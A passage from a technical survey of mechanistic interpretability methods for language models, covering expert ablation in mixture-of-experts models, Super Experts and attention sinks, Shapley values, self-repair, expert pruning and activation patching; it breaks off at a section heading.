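The worst result always comes from a rule that the model did not use in training. Rescaling to one makes the experts' combined output too large relative to the residual stream in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and omitting the rescaling makes it too small in the other two. The DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs with perplexities of 17 and 258,622 keep the same experts and differ only in their gate weights. This strengthens the suspicion that rescaling caused some of the damage in the masking test of that model's "standing committees".

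Smaller mismatches have less consistent effects. When an engineer deletes experts before the softmax in a model with unscaled gate weights, the surviving probabilities rise slightly. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found that this rise lowered the average accuracy of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite over nine tests by 0.8 to 8.5 points, compared with keeping the original probabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that it also worsened perplexity for DeepSeek-V2-Lite (45, against 17 with the original probabilities) but improved it for OLMoE (233 against 352). The two studies removed different experts and measured different outcomes, so their results do not strictly conflict.

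### Super Experts

One striking ablation result in current models came from a search for the source of massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. Su and colleagues traced them to a handful of experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

To find these experts, Su and colleagues recorded the largest value in each expert's output over a sample of text. They call an expert a Super Expert if this value is in the top 0.5% for the whole model, exceeds a tenth of the highest value, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reach 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest value is 64. The definition doesn't depend on how often the router selects an expert.

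Su and colleagues then skipped the Super Experts whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from the whole model or from the same layers. The table shows the same-layer comparison, with scores averaged over several tests.

| Model | Super Experts | Score intact | Score without Super Experts | Score without random experts | Perplexity intact | Perplexity without Super Experts |
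|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, step-by-step reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.0 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 6.31 | 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 | 3.84 | 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 3.33 | 5.18 |

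Random removals barely changed Qwen3's perplexity. Even when Cheng and colleagues switched off the model's 3,072 least active experts, perplexity rose only from 8 to about 11.

The amount of damage depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Without its Super Experts, DeepSeek-R1's loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.44 nats, but its average score fell almost to zero. The tests for reasoning models require long answers, and the models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Most of the tests for direct answers are multiple-choice and require no long text. Qwen3's score fell from 78 to 56 on MMLU, and from 90 to 42 on GSM8K, which requires a written solution.

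The DeepSeek-R1 comparison is harder to interpret than the others because some of the difference may come from how often the removed experts run. Five of its ten Super Experts are shared experts, which run on every token, while a random draw consists almost entirely of experts that run on a few per cent of tokens. Qwen3 has no shared experts, so this problem does not affect its result.

An expert with a large output isn't necessarily important. Three experts in Qwen3's last layer also produce extreme values, but removing them leaves perplexity at 8.71. They come too late in the model to create massive activations that other layers could use.

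Usage counts can fail to identify Super Experts. Ali and colleagues removed the half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts that the router used least. That half included a Super Expert, and the model collapsed. When they kept that expert and removed the other 831, average accuracy was 60.6%, in line with more elaborate selection methods. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) specialised models with optimised prompts and then removed experts from them. They found that some of these models depended on rarely used experts that traffic statistics did not reveal.

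### Massive activations and attention sinks

Su and colleagues explain the damage by what the Super Experts do to the first token of the text. The router gives these experts exceptionally high scores for that token. In Qwen3, the three experts are in consecutive layers, and each adds a very large value to the same coordinate of the 2,048-dimensional residual stream. This produces a massive activation that persists through nearly all later layers.

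Before each attention layer, a normalisation step divides every token's vector by its size. For the first token, the massive activation makes up most of that size, so the division shrinks the vector's other entries. The token's value vector, which is what attention would copy from it to other tokens, is therefore very small. But its key, which attention heads compare with the current token to set their weights, still points in a direction that leads most heads to give the first token most of their weight. This makes the first token an attention sink.

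A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to copy cannot give every token zero weight, but it can put its weight on a token with almost no content. After Su and colleagues removed Qwen3's Super Experts, attention on the first token fell by roughly 90% across many layers. That weight had to go to other tokens, so the heads copied information they normally wouldn't.

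Su and colleagues traced the extreme values to a single weight in each of the three experts. Removing only those three weights, rather than the whole experts, also made the model repeat itself. Dense models can have similar critical weights in a single feed-forward layer.

Su and colleagues also suggest that Super Experts help a model detect where a text should end, which would explain why the damaged models keep generating text past that point. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model without experts, where patterns of activity linked to the critical weights respond strongly to the marker that ends a text.

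### Control or dependence?

The evidence suggests that Super Experts mostly keep the model working and have little effect on which answer it gives. Removing them makes the model fail, much as removing a fuse turns off every appliance in a house even though the fuse doesn't control what the appliances do.

The best reason to think so is the first token's position. Attention only moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing computed at the first token can depend on the rest of the text. Whatever a Super Expert adds there is the same for a question about medicine as for one about law, provided both texts start with the same token, so it cannot steer the model towards one answer or the other. Su and colleagues also found the same Super Experts with English, Chinese, mathematical, legal and medical text, and in both the base model and its later versions.

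This also suggests a better test, in which a researcher replaces each Super Expert's output at the first token with a stored copy. If all texts start the same way, the copy is exact and the model must work normally. Zeroing the output at that position therefore deletes no information about the text, and all the damage it causes is what Li and Janson call spoofing. The same experts also run on some later tokens, where they may do ordinary work. Removing them only there would show how much they contribute to content.

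Other designs avoid this mechanism. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes Softpick, a replacement for the softmax in attention that removes attention sinks and massive activations without reducing what the model can represent. LongCat-Flash suppresses them during training with extra loss terms. A trained model may still fail without its Super Experts, but it needs them because of how it was designed and trained.

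This dependence matters a great deal to anyone compressing the model, but studying the model's Super Experts would reveal little about what determines its answers.

### Knocking out experts with a specific subject

A module that controls content should have a more selective effect, changing some predictions but not others. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, looked for such effects in small models that they trained on Wikipedia text. Each model has eight layers of 1,024 experts, and the router selects experts by how close they are to the token in a 64-dimensional space.

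For each prompt, Ternovtsii and Bilak identified the expert with the largest gate weight in each layer and set its weights to zero, one layer at a time. The largest effect was a KL divergence of 0.468, on the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Removing one expert in the seventh layer cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. On a prompt about time, the largest divergence was 0.289. Averaged over prompts, removing the expert had the largest effect in the first layer (0.232), followed by the seventh (0.162).

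In a second experiment, they stopped the router from selecting a chosen expert, so that another could take its place:

| Blocked expert's subject | Change in probability of words on that subject | KL divergence | KL divergence, random expert blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.139 | 0.000 |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.512 | 0.000 |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Linking words | −0.4% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

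The last two experts had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Also blocking up to 99 neighbours of the time expert made no further difference.

Blocking a random expert is a weak comparison because only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts run on each token. A random expert has roughly a 1% chance of being one of them, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. Blocking another active expert with a similar gate weight would be a fairer test of whether the subject makes a difference.

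A third experiment provides better evidence of selectivity. Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the vector that the place expert adds to the residual stream. The probability of place words fell by 46% on prompts about places and did not change on control prompts. Unlike removing a Super Expert, this changed the model's output on only one subject.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. The models tested have at most 84 million parameters. Ternovtsii and Bilak could assign a clear subject to only about 15% of the experts. Each expert is equivalent to a single neuron, because it responds to one direction in its input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, so removing that expert is likely to affect a much wider mix of predictions.

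## Modules that substitute for or depend on one another

Ablation usually removes one module and leaves the rest in place. This can make important modules look useless, and it can also count the same damage twice. Suppose removing modules X and Y together raises the loss by 0.30 nats. The cost of removing only one of them depends on how they work together:

| How X and Y work | Remove X | Remove Y | Sum of single removals | Remove both |
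|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Each does half the work | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both are needed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Suppose removing two modules together raises a network's loss by 0.30 nats. If either module suffices without the other, they are redundant. Each scores zero when removed alone, but an engineer who deleted both for that reason would raise the loss by 0.30 nats. If both are needed, they are complementary. Removing either one raises the loss by the full 0.30 nats, so the two single-removal scores add up to 0.60 nats, twice the real total.

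Redundancy can also make a minor module appear dominant. If a third module, Z, independently lowers the loss by 0.01 nats, the single-removal scores in the redundant case are 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.01 for Z. Z then has 100% of the measured influence, although removing X and Y together would raise the loss thirty times as much as removing Z.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. Let v(S) be how much the loss falls when the modules in set S are in place, compared with having none of them. With n modules in total, the Shapley value of module i is

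φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of modules in S. This is the same as adding the modules in every possible order and averaging what module i contributes when its turn comes.

Two modules can be added in two orders. If either module suffices, X contributes 0.30 when added first and 0 when added second. If both are needed, X contributes 0 when added first and 0.30 when added second. Its average contribution is 0.15 in both cases, as is Y's.

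The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total, v of all modules.
- Symmetry: two modules that contribute equally to every set have equal values.
- Null player: a module that contributes nothing to any set has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if the outcome is a sum, such as the loss on two texts, each module's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

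Symmetry and efficiency alone force the result of 0.15 each, because X and Y are interchangeable and must share 0.30. No rule with these two properties can distinguish redundant modules from complementary ones. The pairwise interaction can:

I(X, Y) = v({X, Y}) − v({X}) − v({Y}) + v(∅).

The interaction is 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0 = −0.30 if either module suffices, and 0.30 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +0.30 if both are needed. It is zero if each module contributes half of the 0.30. Some papers compute the interaction from the damage caused by removing modules, which reverses its sign when there are two modules.

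Pairwise tests can still miss redundancy in larger groups. If any one of three modules is enough, removing one or two of them from the intact network doesn't reduce performance, so every pairwise test gives zero. Detecting their importance requires removing all three.

The Banzhaf value uses the same contributions but gives every set equal weight:

β_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

For two modules, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value. If any one of three modules suffices for the 0.30 nats, each has a Shapley value of 0.10 but a Banzhaf value of 0.075, because a module contributes only when both others are absent, which is one of the four possible combinations of the other two. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.225, so they need rescaling before they can serve as shares of the total.

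Both values require a measurement for every set of modules. Eight experts form 256 sets, but the 128 experts in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B form about 3 × 10^38, so researchers sample random orders instead. One order of all 6,144 experts in the model takes 6,144 evaluations and gives one noisy estimate per expert. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. Many of the sampled states lack at least half the experts. Cheng and colleagues found that such a model may barely work, so part of the average reflects how experts behave in a broken network.

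*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B by removing combinations of them and measuring accuracy on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. One expert in an early layer had by far the highest value on all three tasks. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. Su and colleagues found a single Super Expert in Mixtral-8x7B, which may well be the same expert.

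The values for arithmetic also predicted performance on GSM8K, where the intact model solved about 65% of the problems. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one expert with a high value. Removing the 40 experts with the highest values lowered accuracy to zero. Accuracy rose slightly when Dixit and colleagues removed only the expert with the lowest value, so the router sometimes selects experts that lower accuracy.

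They also showed that training affects concentration. They trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. With a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, the same removal left accuracy at 50%, because performance depended on more neurons.

### Self-repair

Modules can be redundant even when one comes after the other. When a researcher removes a layer, a later layer sometimes changes its output and makes up for part of the lost effect. Researchers call this self-repair.

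*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied substitution between layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

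Two mechanisms restored part of the lost score. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. In others, late feed-forward layers that normally suppress the preferred token suppressed it less. Both effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout cannot explain these effects.

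The second mechanism works without another module replacing the removed one. Suppose an early module adds 1 point to a token's score, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the early module also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

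self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 points to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

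Part of the repair came from the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Much of the rest came from a few neurons that had been cancelling the head's output, and these neurons differed between prompts.

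### Backups and counterweights

Two papers from 2026 measured in more detail which modules compensate for missing ones. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues returned to GPT-2-small and sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. Earlier work had identified three attention heads that supply the correct name and eight "backup" heads that take over when those are missing. The table shows how much each group adds directly to the correct name's lead over the other name.

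| | Intact model | Three main heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Lead in the model's output | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The main heads contribute more than any other group, yet removing them lowers the lead by only 0.28. The backups make up for 1.11 points of the lost contribution. The other 133 heads make up for 1.16, mostly because they stop lowering the correct name's lead, so the known backups account for only about half the compensation. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group alone.

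To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and after removing the main heads. Removing a backup has a larger effect when the main heads are already gone. They proved that this increase includes interactions of every order between the head and the removed set, so it captures interactions that pairwise tests miss. They also proved that measurements of single modules in an intact network cannot always distinguish an idle backup from a module that does nothing.

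Ranking heads by this growth identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes track those of the main heads, which also requires only the intact model, scored 0.93, but removing the heads it selected came less close to the effect of removing the known backups. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the score for growth fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular and not to damage in general. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms, growth agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

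Do backups switch on when something fails, or do they respond to the main signal all the time? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the second. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much each later module contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line:

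contribution = a + γλ,

with constants a and γ for each module. A module that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. A negative γ means that the module contributes more as the main signal weakens, which makes it what Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight. Of the 81 later modules they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values between them fairly well.

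On this account, ablation reveals a balance that already exists in the intact network. This fits the GPT-2 figures, where the heads outside the two named groups together opposed the answer before any ablation. But the large models performed only one task, and the researchers chose modules whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different for other tasks or modules.

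Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of an image model with same-sized disturbances unrelated to what the block computes, and finds that compensation depends on the content. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) finds that in models for tabular data, later layers recover the performance lost by skipping a middle or late layer, but mostly cannot recover what is lost by skipping an early one.

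### Does a compensated module count as influential?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a module is irrelevant or important if the network fully compensates for its removal. McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causality, which concern what caused a particular event, might help. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle. These theories get the same result by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

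Researchers can run the same test in a network by removing the module while holding the backups at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads fixed, removing the three main heads reduced the lead by a further 0.57 points.

Whether the main heads should count as influential depends on the purpose. They supplied most of the lead, so they count when explaining how the network produced this answer, but not when deciding whether to delete them or whether disabling them would stop the behaviour, because the behaviour survives without them. A module has a veto only if the network fails without it, so a module whose loss is fully compensated for does not dominate in that sense. The main heads and their backups may still dominate as a group, so a study that finds no dominant module should also test groups.

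### Redundancy among experts

Experts in the same layer may be redundant because they receive the same input and the layer adds up their outputs. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of a token's eight active experts with little average loss, though not in the last layer.

*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) looks for overlap in what experts compute. It averages each expert's output over a sample of text, then uses an entropy-based effective number to measure how many independent directions the averages span. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, this and two related measures never exceeded 63 to 65% of the number of experts. But a low value can also come from outputs of unequal size. Two perpendicular outputs of lengths 3 and 1 do not overlap, yet their effective number is only 1.38 because the larger one has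 90% of the total squared length. A few experts with very large outputs could therefore make a layer look redundant.

Engineers who delete experts have a practical reason to study such relationships, since two experts may be safe to remove separately but not together. Zhang (2026), in *SHAPE*, applies a Shapley-style score to this problem. The method records which sets of k experts the router selects on text from one task, and defines the value of a set as the number of times the router selected exactly that set. An expert's score is then an average over the sets it belongs to:

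score of i = average of (1/k) × [v(A) − α_i N(A, i)].

Here v(A) is the count for set A, and N(A, i) is the number of different observed sets that contain all of A's experts other than i. A high N suggests that the others often run without i, so i may be replaceable. The factor α_i is the largest value that makes no term negative. In each layer, SHAPE keeps the smallest group of experts that holds a chosen fraction of the total score.

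Zhang reports competitive accuracy for three models after removing 20% and 40% of their experts without retraining. But the score is a usage statistic that accounts for which experts run together. It does not measure loss or the experts' outputs, and the guarantees of the true Shapley value do not apply to it. Taken literally, the scaling rule also gives a score of zero to an expert that always runs with the same partners, however often the router selects them, because α_i then cancels the whole count. Yet the partners might depend on that expert.

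### HOPE

Tseng and colleagues include the experts' outputs. Their method, HOPE (Higher-Order Pruning of Experts), chooses the experts to delete as a group. It starts from the substitution error, which involves both the deleted experts and their replacements. Since the replacements depend on which experts are deleted, the method minimises a quantity that involves only the deleted ones:

Z = (Σ g_j |E_j|)², summed over the deleted experts that the router would have selected,

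where |E_j| is the length of expert j's output. They proved that the squared substitution error is at most (1 + ρ)² Z, where ρ is the ratio between the longest and shortest expert outputs in the layer. This is a loose limit. If the longest output is ten times the shortest, the error could be anywhere up to 121 times Z.

Multiplying out the square gives one term for each expert and one for each pair. HOPE averages these terms over a sample of text and stores them in a matrix:

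F_ij = average of g_i |E_i| × g_j |E_j| over the tokens on which experts i and j both run.

To choose which experts to delete, it solves a quadratic programme, which means minimising a sum of products under fixed constraints:

minimise Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j F_ij,

where p_i is 1 if expert i goes and 0 if it stays, and the p_i must add up to the number of experts to delete. Suppose three experts have diagonal entries of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and two of them must go. Ranking them separately would remove the first two. But if F₁₂ is 0.9 and F₁₃ is 0.1, removing experts 1 and 2 costs 1.0 + 1.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.9, while removing 1 and 3 costs only 2.5.

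In GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 128 experts per layer, the off-diagonal entries average 33% of the diagonal ones. There are so many of them that if 64 experts with average entries were deleted, the pairs would make up about 95% of the sum. Their share is this large partly because of how HOPE averages. Its proof requires an average over all tokens, which would give little weight to pairs that seldom run together. In practice, HOPE averages only over tokens on which both experts run, so a pair that runs together on one token in 10,000 can count as much as a pair that does so on half of them. Tseng and colleagues chose this to protect rare but strong combinations, but their optimality result does not cover it.

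F also ignores whether two experts' outputs point in the same direction, because it multiplies only their lengths. Suppose two experts each add a vector of length 1 after weighting. If the vectors point the same way, removing both experts takes away a vector with squared length 4. If they are perpendicular, the squared length is 2, and if they are opposite, they cancel and removing both changes nothing. Z is 4 in all three cases. The matrix therefore records joint activity and size, and a large entry does not show that the experts cooperate. Entries also cannot be negative, so HOPE always treats deleting a pair as worse than the two separate deletions combined.

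Even so, the pair terms seem to help. Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with four methods that score experts separately. They used three models of up to 122 billion parameters and two calibration texts, one of programming exercises and one of records from software agents. They deleted 10 to 50% of the experts and tested the models on a set of eight standard tests and on a harder software-engineering test, which gave 54 conditions. HOPE ranked first in 39% of them and had the best average rank, 2.07 out of 5. Its average rank was 1.58 at the highest deletion rates. With 40 to 50% of the experts deleted, it beat REAP on every run of the software-engineering test, by 2.8 points on average.

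REAP is the most informative comparison, because HOPE without its pair terms chooses the same experts as REAP. On the eight standard tests, the intact Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averages 48.9, and the pruned versions score as follows:

| Experts deleted | HOPE, programming text | REAP, programming text | HOPE, agent records | REAP, agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 48.4 |
| 25% | 48.5 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
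| 40% | 46.9 | 43.2 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| 50% | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 42.6 |

Most of HOPE's advantage here comes from one condition, the 40% deletion with programming text. The tests also add some noise to the averages. On one test, the intact model scores 0.35% and the version with half its experts removed by HOPE scores 10%, a difference that is unlikely to reflect greater knowledge.

The calibration text affects which experts HOPE deletes. Repeated runs on the same kind of text selected nearly the same experts, with a Jaccard similarity above 0.95, but selections from the two kinds of text had a similarity of only 0.60. The corresponding figure for REAP was 0.61. HOPE also treats each layer separately, so it cannot detect whether a later layer would compensate for a deleted expert.

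## Swapping a module's activity between two runs

Activation patching copies a module's activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If the answer changes, the module carries some of the information that differs between the two inputs. Patching therefore suits narrower questions than removal, which takes away everything a module does. For example, it can help identify which modules make a model answer "Rome" rather than "Paris".

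### One pair of prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. Call the first the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one. The standard procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, takes three runs:

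1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the modules' outputs.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the result.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one module's output with the stored one.

The usual outcome is the lead, which here is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", before the softmax. Dividing the change in the lead by the full distance between the two prompts gives a normalised score:

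patching score = (patched lead − corrupted lead) / (clean lead − corrupted lead).

Suppose the lead is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and patching one layer raises the corrupted lead to −1. The score is 3/8, or 0.375. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the lead, and 1 means it fully restored the clean lead. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that scores can also fall outside this range. A module that works against the correct answer has a negative score.

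Measuring the probability of the correct answer can hide modules that oppose that answer. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2-small on sentences with two names, the corrupted prompt left the original prompt's correct name with a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using this measure, they missed a head already known to oppose the correct name, but they found it when they measured the correct name's lead over the other name.

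The lead can make a patch that merely damages the model look helpful, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly. In the example, a patch that left the model favouring neither city would move the lead from −4 to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

### What a pair of prompts cannot reveal

A module that does the same thing on both prompts has a patching score of zero, however essential it is. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds modules that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses modules that recognise a question about political leaders or make the answer a country, because those are equally necessary for both prompts.

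Patching finds what makes a network give one answer rather than another, so it can miss modules the network depends on, which removal would find. The Super Experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are an extreme case. The model fails without them, but patching their output at the first token has no effect because both landmark prompts start with "The", which makes that output identical in the two runs.

The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment measures. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the modules that track the language, while patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would locate those that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls. The same module could rank first for one pair of prompts and score zero for another, so a claim of dominance based on patching applies only to the kind of difference tested.

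### Restoring a damaged run and damaging a clean one

The procedure above, called denoising, copies the module's clean activity into a corrupted run to test whether the module is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, called noising, copies its corrupted activity into a clean run to test whether the module is necessary to keep the answer.

They can give opposite results. Suppose the answer depends on modules A and B:

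| How A and B work | Restore A alone | Damage A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either suffices | Answer restored | No effect |

Damaging one module at a time therefore misses redundant modules, as ablation does, while restoring one at a time misses complementary ones. Automated searches can have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores modules one by one and leaves each in its clean state if nothing changes. When two modules are both needed, restoring the first has no effect, so the search marks it as unimportant. Restoring the second then recovers the answer, so the search credits only the module it tested last.

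A high restoring score also doesn't show that a module produced the answer on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its stored activity already reflects the head's output, but damaging either the head or the neuron removes the answer. Restoring therefore tends to give late modules high scores, because their activity already includes the results of earlier modules.

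### Total and direct effects

The total and direct effects that McGrath and colleagues compared in their work on self-repair differ in whether later modules may respond to the patch. With z for a module's normal output, z′ for its output on another prompt, and Y for the score of the model's preferred token, they are

total effect = Y(do(module = z′)) − Y,

direct effect = Y(do(module = z′, all others = their original outputs)) − Y.

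The direct effect needs no further run once both outputs are known, because the residual stream is a sum:

direct effect = (z′ − z) · w / σ,

where w is the fixed vector with which the model scores the token and σ is the divisor in the final normalisation step. This treats σ as unchanged by the patch. Only modules at the last token position can have a direct effect, since anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through attention first.

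In McGrath and colleagues' model, total and direct effects agreed poorly except in late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because later layers build on what they compute. The last layers had only direct effects, because little comes after them. In between, self-repair made the two effects differ. In layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. Ranking by direct effect therefore favours the end of the network, while ranking by total effect can understate the middle layers.

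Path patching lets a patched module affect only one chosen later module, which shows whether the patched module influences the answer through that later one.

Older work uses the same terms for different quantities. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these ideas to gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The paper calls this change, caused by editing the prompt, the total effect. The indirect effect is what one module transmits, measured by patching that module while the prompt stays the same. A module's total effect in McGrath and colleagues' sense is thus close to its indirect effect in the 2020 paper.

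Vig and colleagues also found that the effect was strongly concentrated in a few heads. They patched the attention weights of GPT-2-small's heads between sentences containing "she" and "he", and patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. This does not mean that the other 134 heads do nothing, because many of them reduced the effect and so partly cancelled the others' contributions.

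### When the two runs use different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, changing the prompt can change which experts run. When Ternovtsii and Bilak gave one of their small models the word "bank" in one phrase about a river and another about finance, 86% of the experts selected for that word differed. An expert that runs on only one of the prompts has no activity from the other run to swap in.

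Suppose a layer selects experts 1 and 2 in the clean run, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and experts 1 and 3 in the corrupted run, with weights of 0.70 and 0.30. E stands for an expert's output on the clean input and E′ for its output on the corrupted one. A researcher who wants to know what expert 2 contributes has several options:

| Intervention in the corrupted run | Layer output |
|---|---|
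| None | 0.70 E₁′ + 0.30 E₃′ |
| Freeze the routing and add expert 2's clean contribution | 0.70 E₁′ + 0.30 E₃′ + 0.27 E₂ |
| Patch the gates from the clean run | 0.73 E₁′ + 0.27 E₂′ |
| Raise expert 2's score just above the highest and let the router choose again | 0.50 E₁′ + 0.50 E₂′ |
| Patch the whole layer's output | 0.73 E₁ + 0.27 E₂ |

Freezing the routing isolates what expert 2 added in the clean run, but three experts then contribute with weights that sum to 1.27, which never happens when the model runs normally. Patching the gates keeps a normal combination of experts but runs them on the corrupted input, so it tests the router's choice more than the experts' computations. It also replaces expert 3 with expert 2, so the effect can't be attributed to expert 2 alone.

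*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses the fourth option. It sets the scores of chosen experts slightly above the highest or below the lowest, and the model then recomputes its selection and gate weights. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) also changes only the routing. It compares the experts selected for a token with another set that would have given a lower loss.

A finer separation may be possible. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) points out that the router's scores are a linear function of the vector it receives. That vector therefore splits into a part that determines the scores and a part that doesn't affect them. Patching only the second part would change the experts' input without changing which experts the layer selects.

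### One expert in layer 44

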